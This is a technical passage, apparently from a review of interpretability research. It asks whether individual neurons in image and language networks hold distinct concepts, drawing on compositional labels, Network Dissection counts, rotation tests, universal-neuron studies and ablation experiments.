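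From these limits, the method calculates the highest IoU that a partial formula could reach if more concepts were added, and an IoU that it is certain to reach. If extensions of formula A can reach at most 0.09 and an extension of formula B is certain to reach 0.10, the method can discard A and all its extensions. It explores the most promising partial formulas first and stops when none of those left could beat the best formula found. For the ResNet-18, it calculated the exact IoU of only 47 formulas per neuron on average. The search took about an hour and a half per neuron, roughly as long as ordinary beam search.

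La Rosa and Gilpin compared the best formulas of up to three concepts with those from beam search, using a beam of five and 1,198 concepts. Their presentation at the ICML conference in 2026 adds a fourth network, EfficientViT, for which La Rosa and Gilpin report that beam search missed the best formula for 26 per cent of neurons. This table also divides the misses by type:

| Network | Neurons with a missed optimum | Different concepts | Same concepts, lower IoU | Same concepts, same IoU |
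|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 76% | 6% | 17% |
| AlexNet | 23% | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| EfficientViT | 26% | 67% | 25% | 8% |

The last three columns give shares of the misses. In most cases the best formula uses at least one concept that the beam-search formula lacks. The examples from the ResNet-18 show how close two quite different descriptions of one neuron can be:

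| Unit | Best formula | IoU | Beam-search formula | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | (house AND NOT outdoor garage) OR roof | 0.1633 | (house AND NOT manufactured home) OR roof | 0.1632 |
| 70 | (bed AND NOT brown) OR ball pit | 0.0611 | bed OR ball pit OR pillow | 0.0610 |
| 41 | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop | 0.0691 | butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat | 0.0687 |
| 56 | (table OR chair) AND dining room | 0.0508 | (table AND dining room) OR lamp | 0.0451 |
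| 92 | (highway AND NOT sky) OR bridge | 0.0440 | (highway OR bridge) AND NOT sky | 0.0440 |

Unit 41 has two formulas that share only one concept and differ by 0.0004 in IoU. If one neuron can have two such different labels, two neurons with different labels need not differ much. A very small change in where a neuron fires could switch it from one formula to the other. La Rosa and Gilpin accept that formulas with very different concepts may reach similar scores, and they suggest reporting every formula within a set distance of the best as one remedy. By that standard, two neurons would count as different only if their lists of good formulas did not overlap.

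Unit 92 is an example of an exact tie. Its two formulas differ only at positions annotated as both bridge and sky. If the dataset has no such positions, the formulas cover exactly the same pixels. Mu and Andreas seem to treat reordered formulas as the same label, but that would not catch this tie, because no reordering turns one formula into the other. Catching such ties would require comparing the pixels that the formulas cover instead of their wording.

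Search settings can also change a label. Mu and Andreas used a beam of ten and labelled unit 39 "pool table OR pillow OR swimming pool". La Rosa and Gilpin used a beam of five and a slightly different list of concepts, and got "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow". The optimal search gives the same label as Mu and Andreas's. But the narrower search would have kept the word "bed", which unit 39 shares with unit 34 at length one, so the two neurons would have looked more alike.

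Near-ties between formulas are a bigger problem for the count than the search missing the best formula, because even a perfect search would give units X and Y different formulas.

### What longer formulas do reveal

This does not mean that the formulas are arbitrary. If a mask were unrelated to a concept of any size, their expected IoU would be at most 0.005, the share of positions that the mask covers. The mean IoU of the one-word labels is 0.059, about twelve times as high. Picking the best of 1,105 concepts explains some of that difference, but probably not all of it.

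There is also evidence that the added concepts capture something real. Mu and Andreas measured how accurate the whole network was on inputs that made a given neuron fire. In the image model, the network was more accurate when the active neuron had a higher IoU. The correlation was 0.31 for formulas of ten concepts and grew with formula length, which we would not expect if the added concepts were only padding.

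The results for the language model give less support. The correlation there is negative, at −0.60 for formulas of three concepts, and stronger for shorter formulas. Mu and Andreas explain that a neuron well described by a simple rule is probably relying on a shortcut, such as treating the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. Short formulas are better at finding these neurons.

One experiment tests an added concept more directly. The formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" predicts that the colour of the water matters, while the single word "water" does not. Turning the water blue in the swimming hole picture changed the network's answer, as the longer formula predicted.

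Longer formulas can therefore describe a neuron better, and some, like those of the two corridor neurons, show differences that a single word misses. But a better description of each neuron doesn't show that the neurons differ from each other. X and Y in the bathroom example are nearly the same neuron, even though both have much better labels at length three than at length one.

### Better tests of whether neurons differ

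The most direct test measures the IoU between two neurons' masks, without using labels. By chance, two unrelated masks that each cover 0.5 per cent of positions would overlap on 0.0025 per cent, for an IoU of about 0.0025. Near-copies such as X and Y score 0.98. This test would show whether the five bathroom neurons form one group or two. Similarity scores based on full activations also compare neurons directly, without needing a threshold.

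A second option is to swap formulas between neurons. One would find each neuron's formula on half of the images, then score every neuron on the other half with its own formula and with every other neuron's. If a neuron does almost as well with another neuron's formula, the difference between the two labels means little. In the bathroom example, swapping lowers each unit's score of 0.473 by only 0.011. Using new images matters because Mu and Andreas selected and scored each formula on the same data, which favours formulas that happen to fit those images.

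One can also check whether a neuron keeps its label when the probing dataset changes. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) sample images from the original dataset with replacement to make a new one of the same size, so some images appear several times and others not at all. They then label the neuron again, and repeat this many times to get a set of plausible labels.

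Yan and colleagues tried this on a ResNet-50 that classifies everyday objects, using 100 resampled datasets. For each neuron, they collected the most frequent labels until these accounted for at least 95 of the 100 runs. Labels from Network Dissection were fairly stable and concrete. CLIP-Dissect, which matches neurons to words using a model trained on images and text, gave more varied and abstract labels, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection may be steadier because it uses the location of a concept within the image. These experiments used one-word labels, so formulas of three or ten concepts may not be as stable.

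Their theory gives a reason to expect less stability from longer formulas. The IoU measured on a probing dataset is only an estimate of the IoU on all inputs of that kind. Yan and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the estimates for all candidate labels are within r of the true values, where

r = √( ln(2|C| / δ) / (2n) )

Here |C| is the number of candidate labels and n is the number of examples on which the neuron fires or the label holds. More candidates make the margin wider because one of them is more likely to score well by chance. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

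The language model's probing dataset has 10,000 sentence pairs, so n is at most 10,000. At 95 per cent confidence, r is then at least 0.024 for 4,000 one-word labels and at least 0.039 for the roughly 580 billion formulas of three concepts. The chosen formula's score may be too high by r and the best formula's too low by r, so the guarantee allows the chosen formula to fall short of the best by 2r, or 0.078. Many formulas in this model differ only in whether they exclude "outside" or "there", and their scores probably differ by much less than that.

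This is a worst-case margin, and typical errors will be smaller. As Yan and colleagues point out, their bound doesn't account for relations between the candidates, and similar formulas tend to be overrated or underrated together. But their guarantee that the right label is in the set depends on a clear gap between the best label and the runner-up. For unit 45, two rival formulas differ by about 0.0001. Under the bound, telling them apart with 95 per cent confidence among 12 billion candidates would require over five billion independent examples. Having many pixels doesn't solve the problem, because neighbouring pixels in an image are far from independent.

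Resampling could also give the uniqueness count the baseline it lacks. One would split the images in half and find each neuron's formula separately on each half. Because the neuron is the same, any difference between its two formulas would come from the data or the search. If 90 per cent of neurons kept their formula, different formulas would be fairly good evidence that two neurons differ. If only 10 per cent did, a layer of near-copies could have almost as many unique formulas as the real one.

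Mu and Andreas report that the rise in mean IoU between lengths one and ten is statistically significant (p = 2 × 10⁻⁹), but mean IoU would almost certainly have risen somewhat whatever the neurons did. Testing whether a single label fits better than chance is also harder with long formulas. To keep the risk of a false match for one neuron at 5 per cent, the simplest correction for multiple tests requires a p-value below about 0.00005 with 1,105 words and below 4 × 10⁻¹² with 12 billion formulas. Passing such a test would show only that the neuron is related to its formula, while specialisation requires that the formula fit this neuron better than it fits the others.

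A shuffled baseline would control directly for the flexibility of the search. One would move each neuron's masks to randomly chosen other images, which keeps their size and shape but breaks their link to the annotations, and then run the same search. The scores would show how much of the rise from 0.059 to 0.099 the search can produce when masks and annotations are unrelated. The labels would show how many repeats to expect at each length, using the real concept sizes and the real beam instead of assuming that every label is equally likely. Mu and Andreas report no such baseline for either of their networks.

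## How many different concepts does a layer of neurons hold?

Counting identical formulas is a poor way to find out whether neurons share concepts, because a tiny difference in firing can change a long formula. An older measure, from 2017, counts how many different one-word labels appear in a layer. As the layer gets more neurons, this number should level off if neurons share concepts and keep rising if each neuron has its own.

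### Distinct concepts and concepts that occur once

Bau and colleagues call this measure the number of unique detectors. They give each neuron its best single concept, discard every neuron whose IoU does not exceed 0.04, and count the different concepts that remain. "Unique" here means distinct. In the concept uniqueness of Mu and Andreas, a label is unique only if exactly one neuron has it. Three imaginary layers of four neurons show the difference:

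| Labels in the layer | Number of unique detectors | Concept uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| dog, car, tree, bed | 4 | 100% |
| dog, dog, dog, car | 2 | 50% |
| dog, dog, car, car | 2 | 0% |

Mu and Andreas did not apply the cut-off when they counted labels, so their ResNet-18 layer probably has considerably fewer unique detectors than its roughly 196 different one-word labels.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives exact counts for VGG-16, an image classifier trained on 365 types of scene. The 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer matched 93 concepts: 51 kinds of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. At least 419 neurons therefore either match the same concept as another neuron or match nothing on the list well enough. The counts don't show how many fall into each group, but many concepts, including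 "airplane" and "head", matched several neurons. If only 200 neurons had matched a concept, there would still be more than two per concept on average.

The figure of 93 isn't comparable with counts from 2017 because the 2020 experiment used the top 1 per cent of activations instead of the top 0.5 per cent, and 1,825 concepts instead of 1,197. It also used a separate computer vision model, rather than human annotators, to mark where each concept appeared. The count also varies with depth. Two layers earlier, VGG-16's neurons matched 70 concepts, with far fewer objects (28) but slightly more parts (25).

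### What happens when the layer gets wider

Bau and colleagues (2017) tested whether a layer with more neurons detects more concepts. They tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 neurons to 768 and trained the network on Places365. Its accuracy was about half a percentage point below that of the standard AlexNet, but the wider layer had many more detectors and detected more distinct concepts. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons, did not significantly increase the number of distinct concepts.

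The first step changed the network's design as well as its width. The standard AlexNet has several fully connected layers between the last convolutional layer and the output. Bau and colleagues removed these, averaged each neuron's activation map over the image, and connected the averages directly to the output. Some of the extra concepts may come from this change. It is less likely to explain the levelling-off after 768, because the still wider networks probably had the same design.

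*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same research, adds a network that also triples the earlier convolutional layers, except the first. This network was about half a point more accurate than the standard AlexNet, and it too had many more distinct concepts.

Bau and colleagues offer two explanations for the ceiling. AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or only a limited number of concepts may help in telling scenes apart. The ceiling could also come from the list of concepts, since a wider layer could gain neurons for things missing from Broden without raising the count.

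A comparison with ResNet-152 supports the first explanation. Its last convolutional layer has 2,048 neurons, as many as the widest AlexNet. Bau and colleagues trained it on the same scenes and scored it against the same list, and it matched far more distinct concepts, so neither the task nor the list can by itself explain AlexNet's ceiling. The AlexNet layer of 768 neurons matched at most about 120 of the 1,197 concepts, so AlexNet had not used up the list either.

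The task still affects what neurons respond to. An AlexNet trained on scenes held more distinct concepts than one trained on objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. Another AlexNet, trained to colour black-and-white pictures, had almost no colour detectors because its input contained no colour.

The list of concepts also lowers the count because it is coarse as well as incomplete. Bau and colleagues merged labels in Broden that differ only by a position word, such as "left" or "top", so a neuron for left legs and a neuron for right legs would both count as "leg". People described another AlexNet neuron as responding to horizontal lines, but its label was "crosswalk". Repeating the width experiment with a larger, finer list would show how much this matters. If the number of distinct concepts then kept rising between 768 and 2,048 neurons, the original levelling-off would be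 partly due to Broden.

### Why rotating the layer removes most of the concepts

Counting concepts neuron by neuron makes sense only if single neurons are special in some way. The activations of AlexNet's 256 neurons at one position in an image can be treated as a point in a 256-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. Rotating the axes gives 256 new units, each a weighted sum of all the original activations. The rotation loses no information, because reversing it recovers the original activations exactly.

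Bau and colleagues used such a rotation to test two hypotheses. The first, which was the default assumption at the time, was that concepts appear along most directions in the space, so a random mixture of neurons would match a concept about as often as a single neuron does. The second was that training lines up concepts with individual neurons. The researchers randomly rotated the 256 neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and labelled the new units in the usual way. The rotated layer had 80 per cent fewer distinct concepts than the original. When they tried rotations of different sizes, the number of concepts fell gradually as the rotation grew.

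Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and found a large drop in both. To check that a network can still use the rotated layer, they froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the upper ones, once with the original activations and once with rotated ones. Accuracy was 51.9 per cent with the original activations and 51.7 per cent with the rotated ones.

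The loss occurs because a random rotation mixes all 256 neurons into each new unit. The squares of a unit's 256 weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/√256, or 1/16. If one neuron responds to dogs, a typical new unit contains about a sixteenth of its signal, mixed with signals from the other 255. The positions where the new unit is most active will usually have no single concept in common. When Zhou and colleagues looked at the images that activated the mixtures most, a few mixtures still seemed to detect heads, but over the whole dataset these mixtures matched the concept less well than single neurons did.

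This is good evidence that a neuron in this layer is a more meaningful unit than a random direction, but it does not show that each concept has only one neuron. Suppose ten neurons responded identically to dogs. Their combined weight in a new unit would typically be √10/16, or about 0.2, so the dog signal would still be much weaker there than in any of the original ten. A rotation would therefore remove most concepts whether the layer had one neuron per concept or ten. The number of unique detectors includes "dog" only once in either case.

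The test also does not rule out polysemantic neurons. A neuron that fires mainly for dogs and sometimes for cars counts as a dog detector before the rotation, and the rotation dilutes its dog signal in the same way.

### Do separately trained networks arrive at the same neurons?

If a network's task and design determine which concepts its neurons respond to, training it again should produce the same concepts. Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet on scenes four times, with different random starting weights, and all four networks had similar numbers of detectors and of distinct concepts. But two layers can each hold 80 concepts without sharing all of them, and even neurons labelled "dog" in different networks may fire on different pictures.

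Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, had already compared neurons directly, without labels. They trained four AlexNets on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures of objects, again changing only the starting weights. They correlated each neuron's activations with those of every neuron in the same layer of another network. The correlation is 1 if two neurons' activations rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

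In the layer nearest the image, 83 per cent of the first network's neurons had a partner in the second network with a correlation above 0.5. This share fell to 63 per cent in the second layer, 37 per cent in the third and 8 per cent in the fourth, then rose to 25 per cent in the fifth. Bau and colleagues found similar numbers of concepts in the fifth layer from one training run to the next. They used different training pictures, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that networks can hold a similar number of concepts even though most of their neurons have no close counterpart.

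Li and colleagues matched neurons between two networks in two ways. One method let several neurons in the first network share a partner in the second, while the other gave every neuron its own partner. Where the two methods disagreed, the one-to-one matches were often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may share concepts, such as human faces, but devote different numbers of neurons to them. If one network has six neurons for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching must pair the sixth with an almost unrelated neuron.

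Their next experiment fits this idea for the lower layers. They predicted each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty that favoured using few of them. The predictions worked well with an average of 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. From the third layer up, they were poor even without the penalty.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison using GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. They used five copies of each of two sizes, trained from different starting weights. The neurons they studied are in the feed-forward layers, where each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. They recorded activations on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and looked for each neuron's partners in every layer of the other models.

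With so many candidates, some high correlations will occur by chance. Gurnee and colleagues therefore subtracted a baseline from a randomly mixed version of the other model's layers, much like the rotation of AlexNet. For neuron i, the excess correlation is

excess(i) = average over the other models of [best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a mixed unit]

They call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were universal. The share was larger in the smaller GPT-2 and about the same in Pythia-160M, a language model from 2023. A neuron that closely matched one in another model usually matched one in all the others.

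In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, a follow-up on five copies of GPT-2 Small, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) measured the share of neurons that were universal at three points during training. It rose from 4.74 per cent after 100,000 steps to 5.71 per cent after 300,000, and more than 80 per cent of the universal neurons were still universal at the later point.

| Study | Network | Test for a match | Neurons with a match |
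|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2015 | AlexNet, first layer | correlation above 0.5 | 83% |
| Li and colleagues, 2015 | AlexNet, fifth layer | correlation above 0.5 | 25% |
| Gurnee and colleagues, 2024 | GPT2-small | excess correlation above 0.5 | 4.16% |
| Gurnee and colleagues, 2024 | GPT2-medium | excess correlation above 0.5 | about 1.3% |
| Gurnee and colleagues, 2024 | Pythia-160M | excess correlation above 0.5 | 1.26% |
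| Nandan and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-2 Small, 300,000 steps | excess correlation above 0.5 | 5.71% |

Differences in method partly explain the gap between image and language models. If a mixed unit reaches a correlation of 0.2 by chance, a GPT-2 neuron needs more than 0.7 to count as universal, while an AlexNet neuron needs only 0.5. The cut-off is also arbitrary. Nandan and colleagues found that lowering it to 0.4 doubled the final share of universal neurons to 11.33 per cent, while raising it to 0.6 reduced the share to 2.41 per cent.

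### Which neurons recur

Gurnee and colleagues found that the neurons that recur in GPT-2 differ from the rest. They are usually silent and occasionally fire strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. Many respond to a particular word, to the previous token, to a position in the text or to a topic such as medicine. Eighteen of the 26 letters of the alphabet each have a universal neuron that fires most strongly on the letter alone and less strongly on tokens that begin with it.

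A neuron that recurs in other networks can also have near-duplicates in its own. Several letters have more than one such neuron in the same model, and 105 neurons respond to the marker that opens a text. Gurnee and colleagues found very few exact duplicates when they compared the neurons' weights. They think the near-duplicates may differ on rarer inputs, or may compute the same thing with independent errors that average out.

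Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, tested the link between selectivity and recurrence more widely. They scored how easy each neuron was to interpret and measured its highest correlation with any neuron in another network. Across four image models of different designs, the more interpretable neurons tended to have closer counterparts in all 12 comparisons between them. The relation was weaker in three language models. The paper reports how strong this tendency was, but not what share of neurons had a match.

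They also prove that, under certain conditions, the best network gives each neuron exactly one underlying property of the data. The layer must have exactly as many neurons as there are properties, and the network must keep activations non-negative and as small as possible. The proof also assumes an idealised account of how the data arise. Real layers seldom meet these conditions. If a layer has more neurons than it needs, for example, task accuracy does not constrain what the spare dimensions encode, so repeated concepts would be compatible with the theory.

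Other researchers have compared whole sets of axes instead of counting matched neurons. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that the axes of networks trained on natural images and sounds agree across different designs and training goals. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) argues that this happens because a hard task has so few good solutions that separately trained networks end up with the same axes.

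The agreement is much weaker in language models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared Pythia-160M with 12 other models, including a second copy trained from a different starting point. They used one set of sentences to pair each unit in one model with its best match in the other, then measured the correlation between paired units on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original axes gave a higher correlation in all 12 comparisons, but both averages were far below the result for the best possible rotation.

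These units belong to the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each block of the model reads and adds to. Unlike the feed-forward neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied, they have no nonlinear function of their own, so there is less reason to expect them to line up with concepts. De Varda and colleagues point out that the original axes of image networks come much closer to the best possible rotation, and the lack of a nonlinear function could explain part of this contrast. They suggest that language may also require more reuse, since the same units have to carry grammar, word meaning and context at once.

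## Do neurons with the same label do the same job?

Neurons with the same label can do different jobs, because a label describes only when a neuron fires. The effect of firing depends on the neuron's outgoing connections, which the labelling methods ignore. For example, two neurons in a scene classifier could fire on exactly the same beds, and so share a label at every formula length, while one raises the score for "bedroom" and the other raises the score for "youth hostel".

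Neurons are semantically redundant if they respond to similar concepts, and functionally redundant if their effects on the network's output are interchangeable. Labels are relevant only to semantic redundancy. To study functional redundancy, researchers remove neurons from a trained network, usually by setting their activations to zero, and measure what gets worse.

### What removal should show

Suppose a network recognises 100 pictures of bedrooms only by their beds, and two of its neurons, A and B, are labelled "bed". They could be spare copies, so that either is enough for the right answer. They could be copies that pool their signals, so that the network answers "bedroom" only when both fire. Or they could divide the concept, with A responding to the double beds in 60 pictures and B to the bunk beds in the other 40. The table gives the number of bedrooms the network would miss in each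 case.

| Relation between A and B | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare copies | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Copies that pool their signals | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Divided concept | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Removing both neurons gives the same result in every case, so it can't distinguish copies from neurons that divide a concept. Removing one at a time makes spare copies look useless. A proper test needs both measurements and a record of which pictures the network gets wrong, because neurons that divide a concept affect different pictures.

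*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) describes two neurons that could compensate for each other's removal in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. With both removed, the network misclassified more than half of the sixes, but it had classified those same sixes correctly with either one removed. The two neurons may have done the same job, or they may have responded to different strokes, either of which was enough to recognise a six.

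### Which neurons a scene classifier relies on

In their 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues removed neurons from the last convolutional layer, where 512 neurons match 93 concepts, without retraining the network. They tested how well the network could tell each type of scene from all the others, in a balanced test where guessing gives 50 per cent. They ranked the neurons by how much removing each one alone lowered accuracy, then removed groups of neurons and tested the network on new images.

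| Neurons removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for "ski resort" | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

The network beats guessing on ski resorts by 31 points, and 20 neurons, under 4 per cent of the layer, account for about 28 of them. The pattern is similar for other scenes. Removing the 20 most important neurons for a scene lowers its accuracy to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 lowers it by only 3.6 points. The network therefore relies on a different small group of neurons for each type of scene, although one neuron can belong to several groups.

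The experiment was not designed to compare neurons with the same label. The four most important neurons for ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, so removing them together takes away four different concepts.

If two neurons were perfect copies of each other, removing either one alone would do no damage, so both would rank among the 492 least important. Removing all 492 would remove both copies, which should greatly reduce accuracy if the network depended on them. Accuracy fell by 3.7 points, which suggests that perfect copies matter little for recognising ski resorts. Some damage may be hidden, because removing unimportant neurons can also improve accuracy on a single scene. Several of the 20 important neurons may also share a label and either pool their signals or divide the concept between them.

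### The dispute over selective neurons

If neurons specialise, one might expect the most selective ones to matter most. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that they don't. They scored each neuron by how strongly it prefers one class of image:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its preferred class, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. The score is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one.

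They then removed neurons one at a time. In a network for handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage its removal caused (the rank correlation was 0.095). In a network for small photographs, more selective neurons tended to matter less (−0.428), mostly because of the early layers. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, selective neurons were no more important than the rest. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective neurons might be a misleading way to understand a network.

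Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the test but also looked at each class separately. When they removed one bed neuron from an AlexNet trained on scenes, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall neuron lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the neurons, when removed individually, lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, while no single removal lowered overall accuracy by more than 1 point.

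Both findings can be true because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes. A loss of 23 points in one class lowers the average by 23/365, or 0.06 points, and a loss of 15 points lowers it by 0.04. Together, these losses account for about half of the bed neuron's overall effect. Zhou and colleagues found that, within the same network, removing more selective neurons reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy more in the class each neuron affected most.

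Picking out the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the damage, since some class will always do badly by chance. But two checks suggest the effect is real. Removing a single neuron damaged the worst-hit class more than removing a random mixture of neurons did. Zhou and colleagues also used each neuron's concept scores to predict which class its removal would harm most. The predictions were right for 39 per cent of the neurons in networks the predictor had not seen, far more than random guessing would achieve.

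Accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points without the bed neuron, so any other bed neurons in the same layer could not fully replace it. They could still have combined their signals with this neuron's or responded to other kinds of bed.

A network may rely on selective neurons even if it could have learned its task without them. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) added a penalty on selectivity to the training objective. A ResNet-18 trained this way became over 2 per cent more accurate, and a ResNet-20 could lose more than half of its selectivity with no change in accuracy. Rewarding selectivity made networks perform worse. Leavitt and Morcos also warn that removing neurons one at a time understates the importance of any property that several neurons share. They cite Amjad and colleagues (2018), who found that selective neurons looked unimportant when removed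 one by one but useful when removed cumulatively.

### Ovens, chairs and trees in an image generator

Bau and colleagues also removed neurons from image generators, networks that turn random numbers into pictures. These neurons fire before the picture exists, so the label "oven" means that a neuron is active in the same places where an oven appears in the finished picture.

In a model that generates images of kitchens, many neurons in one layer match "oven" or "chair". Bau and colleagues found that single neurons correlate with ovens of various styles or stools of various shapes and colours, so the neurons don't seem to divide these concepts strictly by appearance. They may divide them in other ways. Of the neurons in this layer that matched a concept, 41 matched parts of objects and 19 matched whole objects.

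One neuron in the same layer, unit 314, is specific to windows. Its activation predicts with 78 per cent accuracy whether a picture will contain a large window. But the generator sometimes produces large windows while unit 314 is inactive, which suggests that other neurons can do the same job.

Bau and colleagues came closer to testing neurons with the same label in an experiment on a generator of church scenes. They ranked the neurons of one layer by their IoU with "tree" and removed the top 20. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent. The buildings stayed the same, and walls that the trees had hidden came into view. Neurons chosen only for their match with "tree" therefore help to draw trees. Other neurons must contribute too, because nearly half of the tree area remained. The reported figure is for the whole group, so it doesn't show whether the 20 neurons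 are copies or each draw different trees.

Neurons that produce the same kind of object can also have different results in different parts of an image. When Bau and colleagues switched on 20 door neurons at the same levels in several places, the generator drew doors whose size and style fitted each building. It drew almost no doors on trees or in the sky. The look of a door thus depends on the rest of the network, so the generator can draw different doors without needing different door neurons.

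### A score for semantic redundancy

Testing every pair of neurons in a layer of 512 would take over 130,000 removals. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) propose a measure that needs less computation, which compares what neurons respond to without removing any.

For each neuron, they collect the images that activate it most and crop them to the relevant part. A foundation model, a large network trained on very varied data, turns each crop into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar content. The average of these lists, ϑ_k, represents neuron k. The redundancy of m neurons is

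redundancy = (1/m) × Σ_k max_{j≠k} cos(ϑ_k, ϑ_j)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The formula finds each neuron's most similar neighbour and averages these similarities over all neurons. Suppose two dog neurons have a similarity of 0.9 and a car neuron has a similarity of 0.3 to its nearest neighbour. The redundancy is then (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3)/3, or 0.7.

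The score depends only on each neuron's nearest neighbour, so a layer with a hundred similar dog neurons can score the same as one with fifty matched pairs for fifty different concepts. A score of 0.84 therefore does not mean that 84 per cent of the neurons are superfluous. Wide layers also tend to score higher simply because each neuron has more candidates for a close neighbour. Dreyer and colleagues found more redundancy in larger and wider networks such as ResNet-101, and suggest that the extra neurons may make these networks more robust.

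They also trained four networks on a small part of ImageNet and varied the training. The table gives the redundancy of each network's second-to-last layer, multiplied by 100, before and after each change. Batch normalisation rescales activations during training.

| Change in training | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | VGG-13 | VGG-13 with batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly switching off 40% of neurons (dropout) | 84.3 → 83.4 | 88.9 → 89.6 | 81.6 → 85.1 | 79.1 → 81.6 |
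| Penalising activation (sparsity) | 84.4 → 44.8 | 89.1 → 70.7 | 81.6 → 52.9 | 79.1 → 82.8 |
| Telling apart 26 classes instead of 2 | 95.0 → 83.6 | 93.8 → 88.3 | 82.2 → 81.5 | 83.8 → 78.9 |

All four networks had less redundancy when the task required more distinctions, as one would expect if neurons with no separate job tend to resemble others. The sparsity penalty reduced redundancy in three of the four networks, and did so far more than any other change.

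Dropout raised redundancy in the VGG networks and made little difference in the ResNets. Morcos and colleagues had predicted that dropout could lead a network to copy information from one neuron to several others, but only as many times as needed to withstand the dropout. As predicted, their networks trained on random labels stayed accurate until the share of neurons removed reached the share switched off in training, and then accuracy fell quickly. Zhou and colleagues added dropout to the last convolutional layer of their AlexNet and found that removing a single neuron then did much less damage to the worst-hit classes. The number of copies in a layer may therefore depend partly on how the network was trained.

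Dreyer and colleagues warn that semantically redundant neurons may not be functionally redundant. A neuron for zebra stripes and a neuron for the stripes of a striped boarfish would count as highly similar, but a network that has to tell the two animals apart may use them for opposite purposes. Removing either neuron should harm the recognition of its own animal.

Dogs may be a similar case on a larger scale. The second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had over a hundred neurons related to dogs. ImageNet contains many breeds, so dividing the concept could help the network tell them apart. Dreyer and colleagues found that this network had learned more specific textures of dog fur than a less thoroughly trained ResNet-50, which used one mop-like concept to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat.

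Neurons with different labels can also share a job. Dreyer and colleagues examined a network that detects skin cancer and had learned to use irrelevant clues such as plasters, rulers and reddened skin. They removed the 40 of 512 neurons whose labels described such clues. When they tinted the test images red, accuracy on non-melanoma samples still fell by over 20 per cent. Neurons without these labels must have been carrying the same information. Retraining the network on altered images worked much better than removing neurons by label.

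### One coarse label for a family of neurons

Some neurons with the same coarse label form an ordered series. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1. All ten respond to curves of any colour, brightness or texture, but each prefers a different orientation.

One of them, unit 3b:379, fires most strongly for curves at its preferred angle and hardly at all once the angle is about 45 degrees off. Curves rotated further inhibit it. Each neuron's response forms a bump when plotted against orientation, and as one neuron stops firing, the next one starts. Together, the ten cover almost every orientation.

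The ten neurons perform the same operation, rotated to different angles. *Curve Circuits* (2021) supports this by describing artificial curve neurons, built by hand from the same principles, that respond much like the real ones. But each neuron passes on information about a different angle. We would expect removing one neuron to do most damage near its preferred angle, with its neighbours making up for some of the loss because their bumps overlap with its own. The family therefore partly divides the concept between neurons and partly duplicates it.

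*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes another such family in the same network, made up of neurons that respond where a finely patterned area meets a smoother one. Each prefers a limited range of orientations, and together they cover all orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports additional curve detectors that appear only in combinations of neurons, so the members of a family need not all be single neurons.

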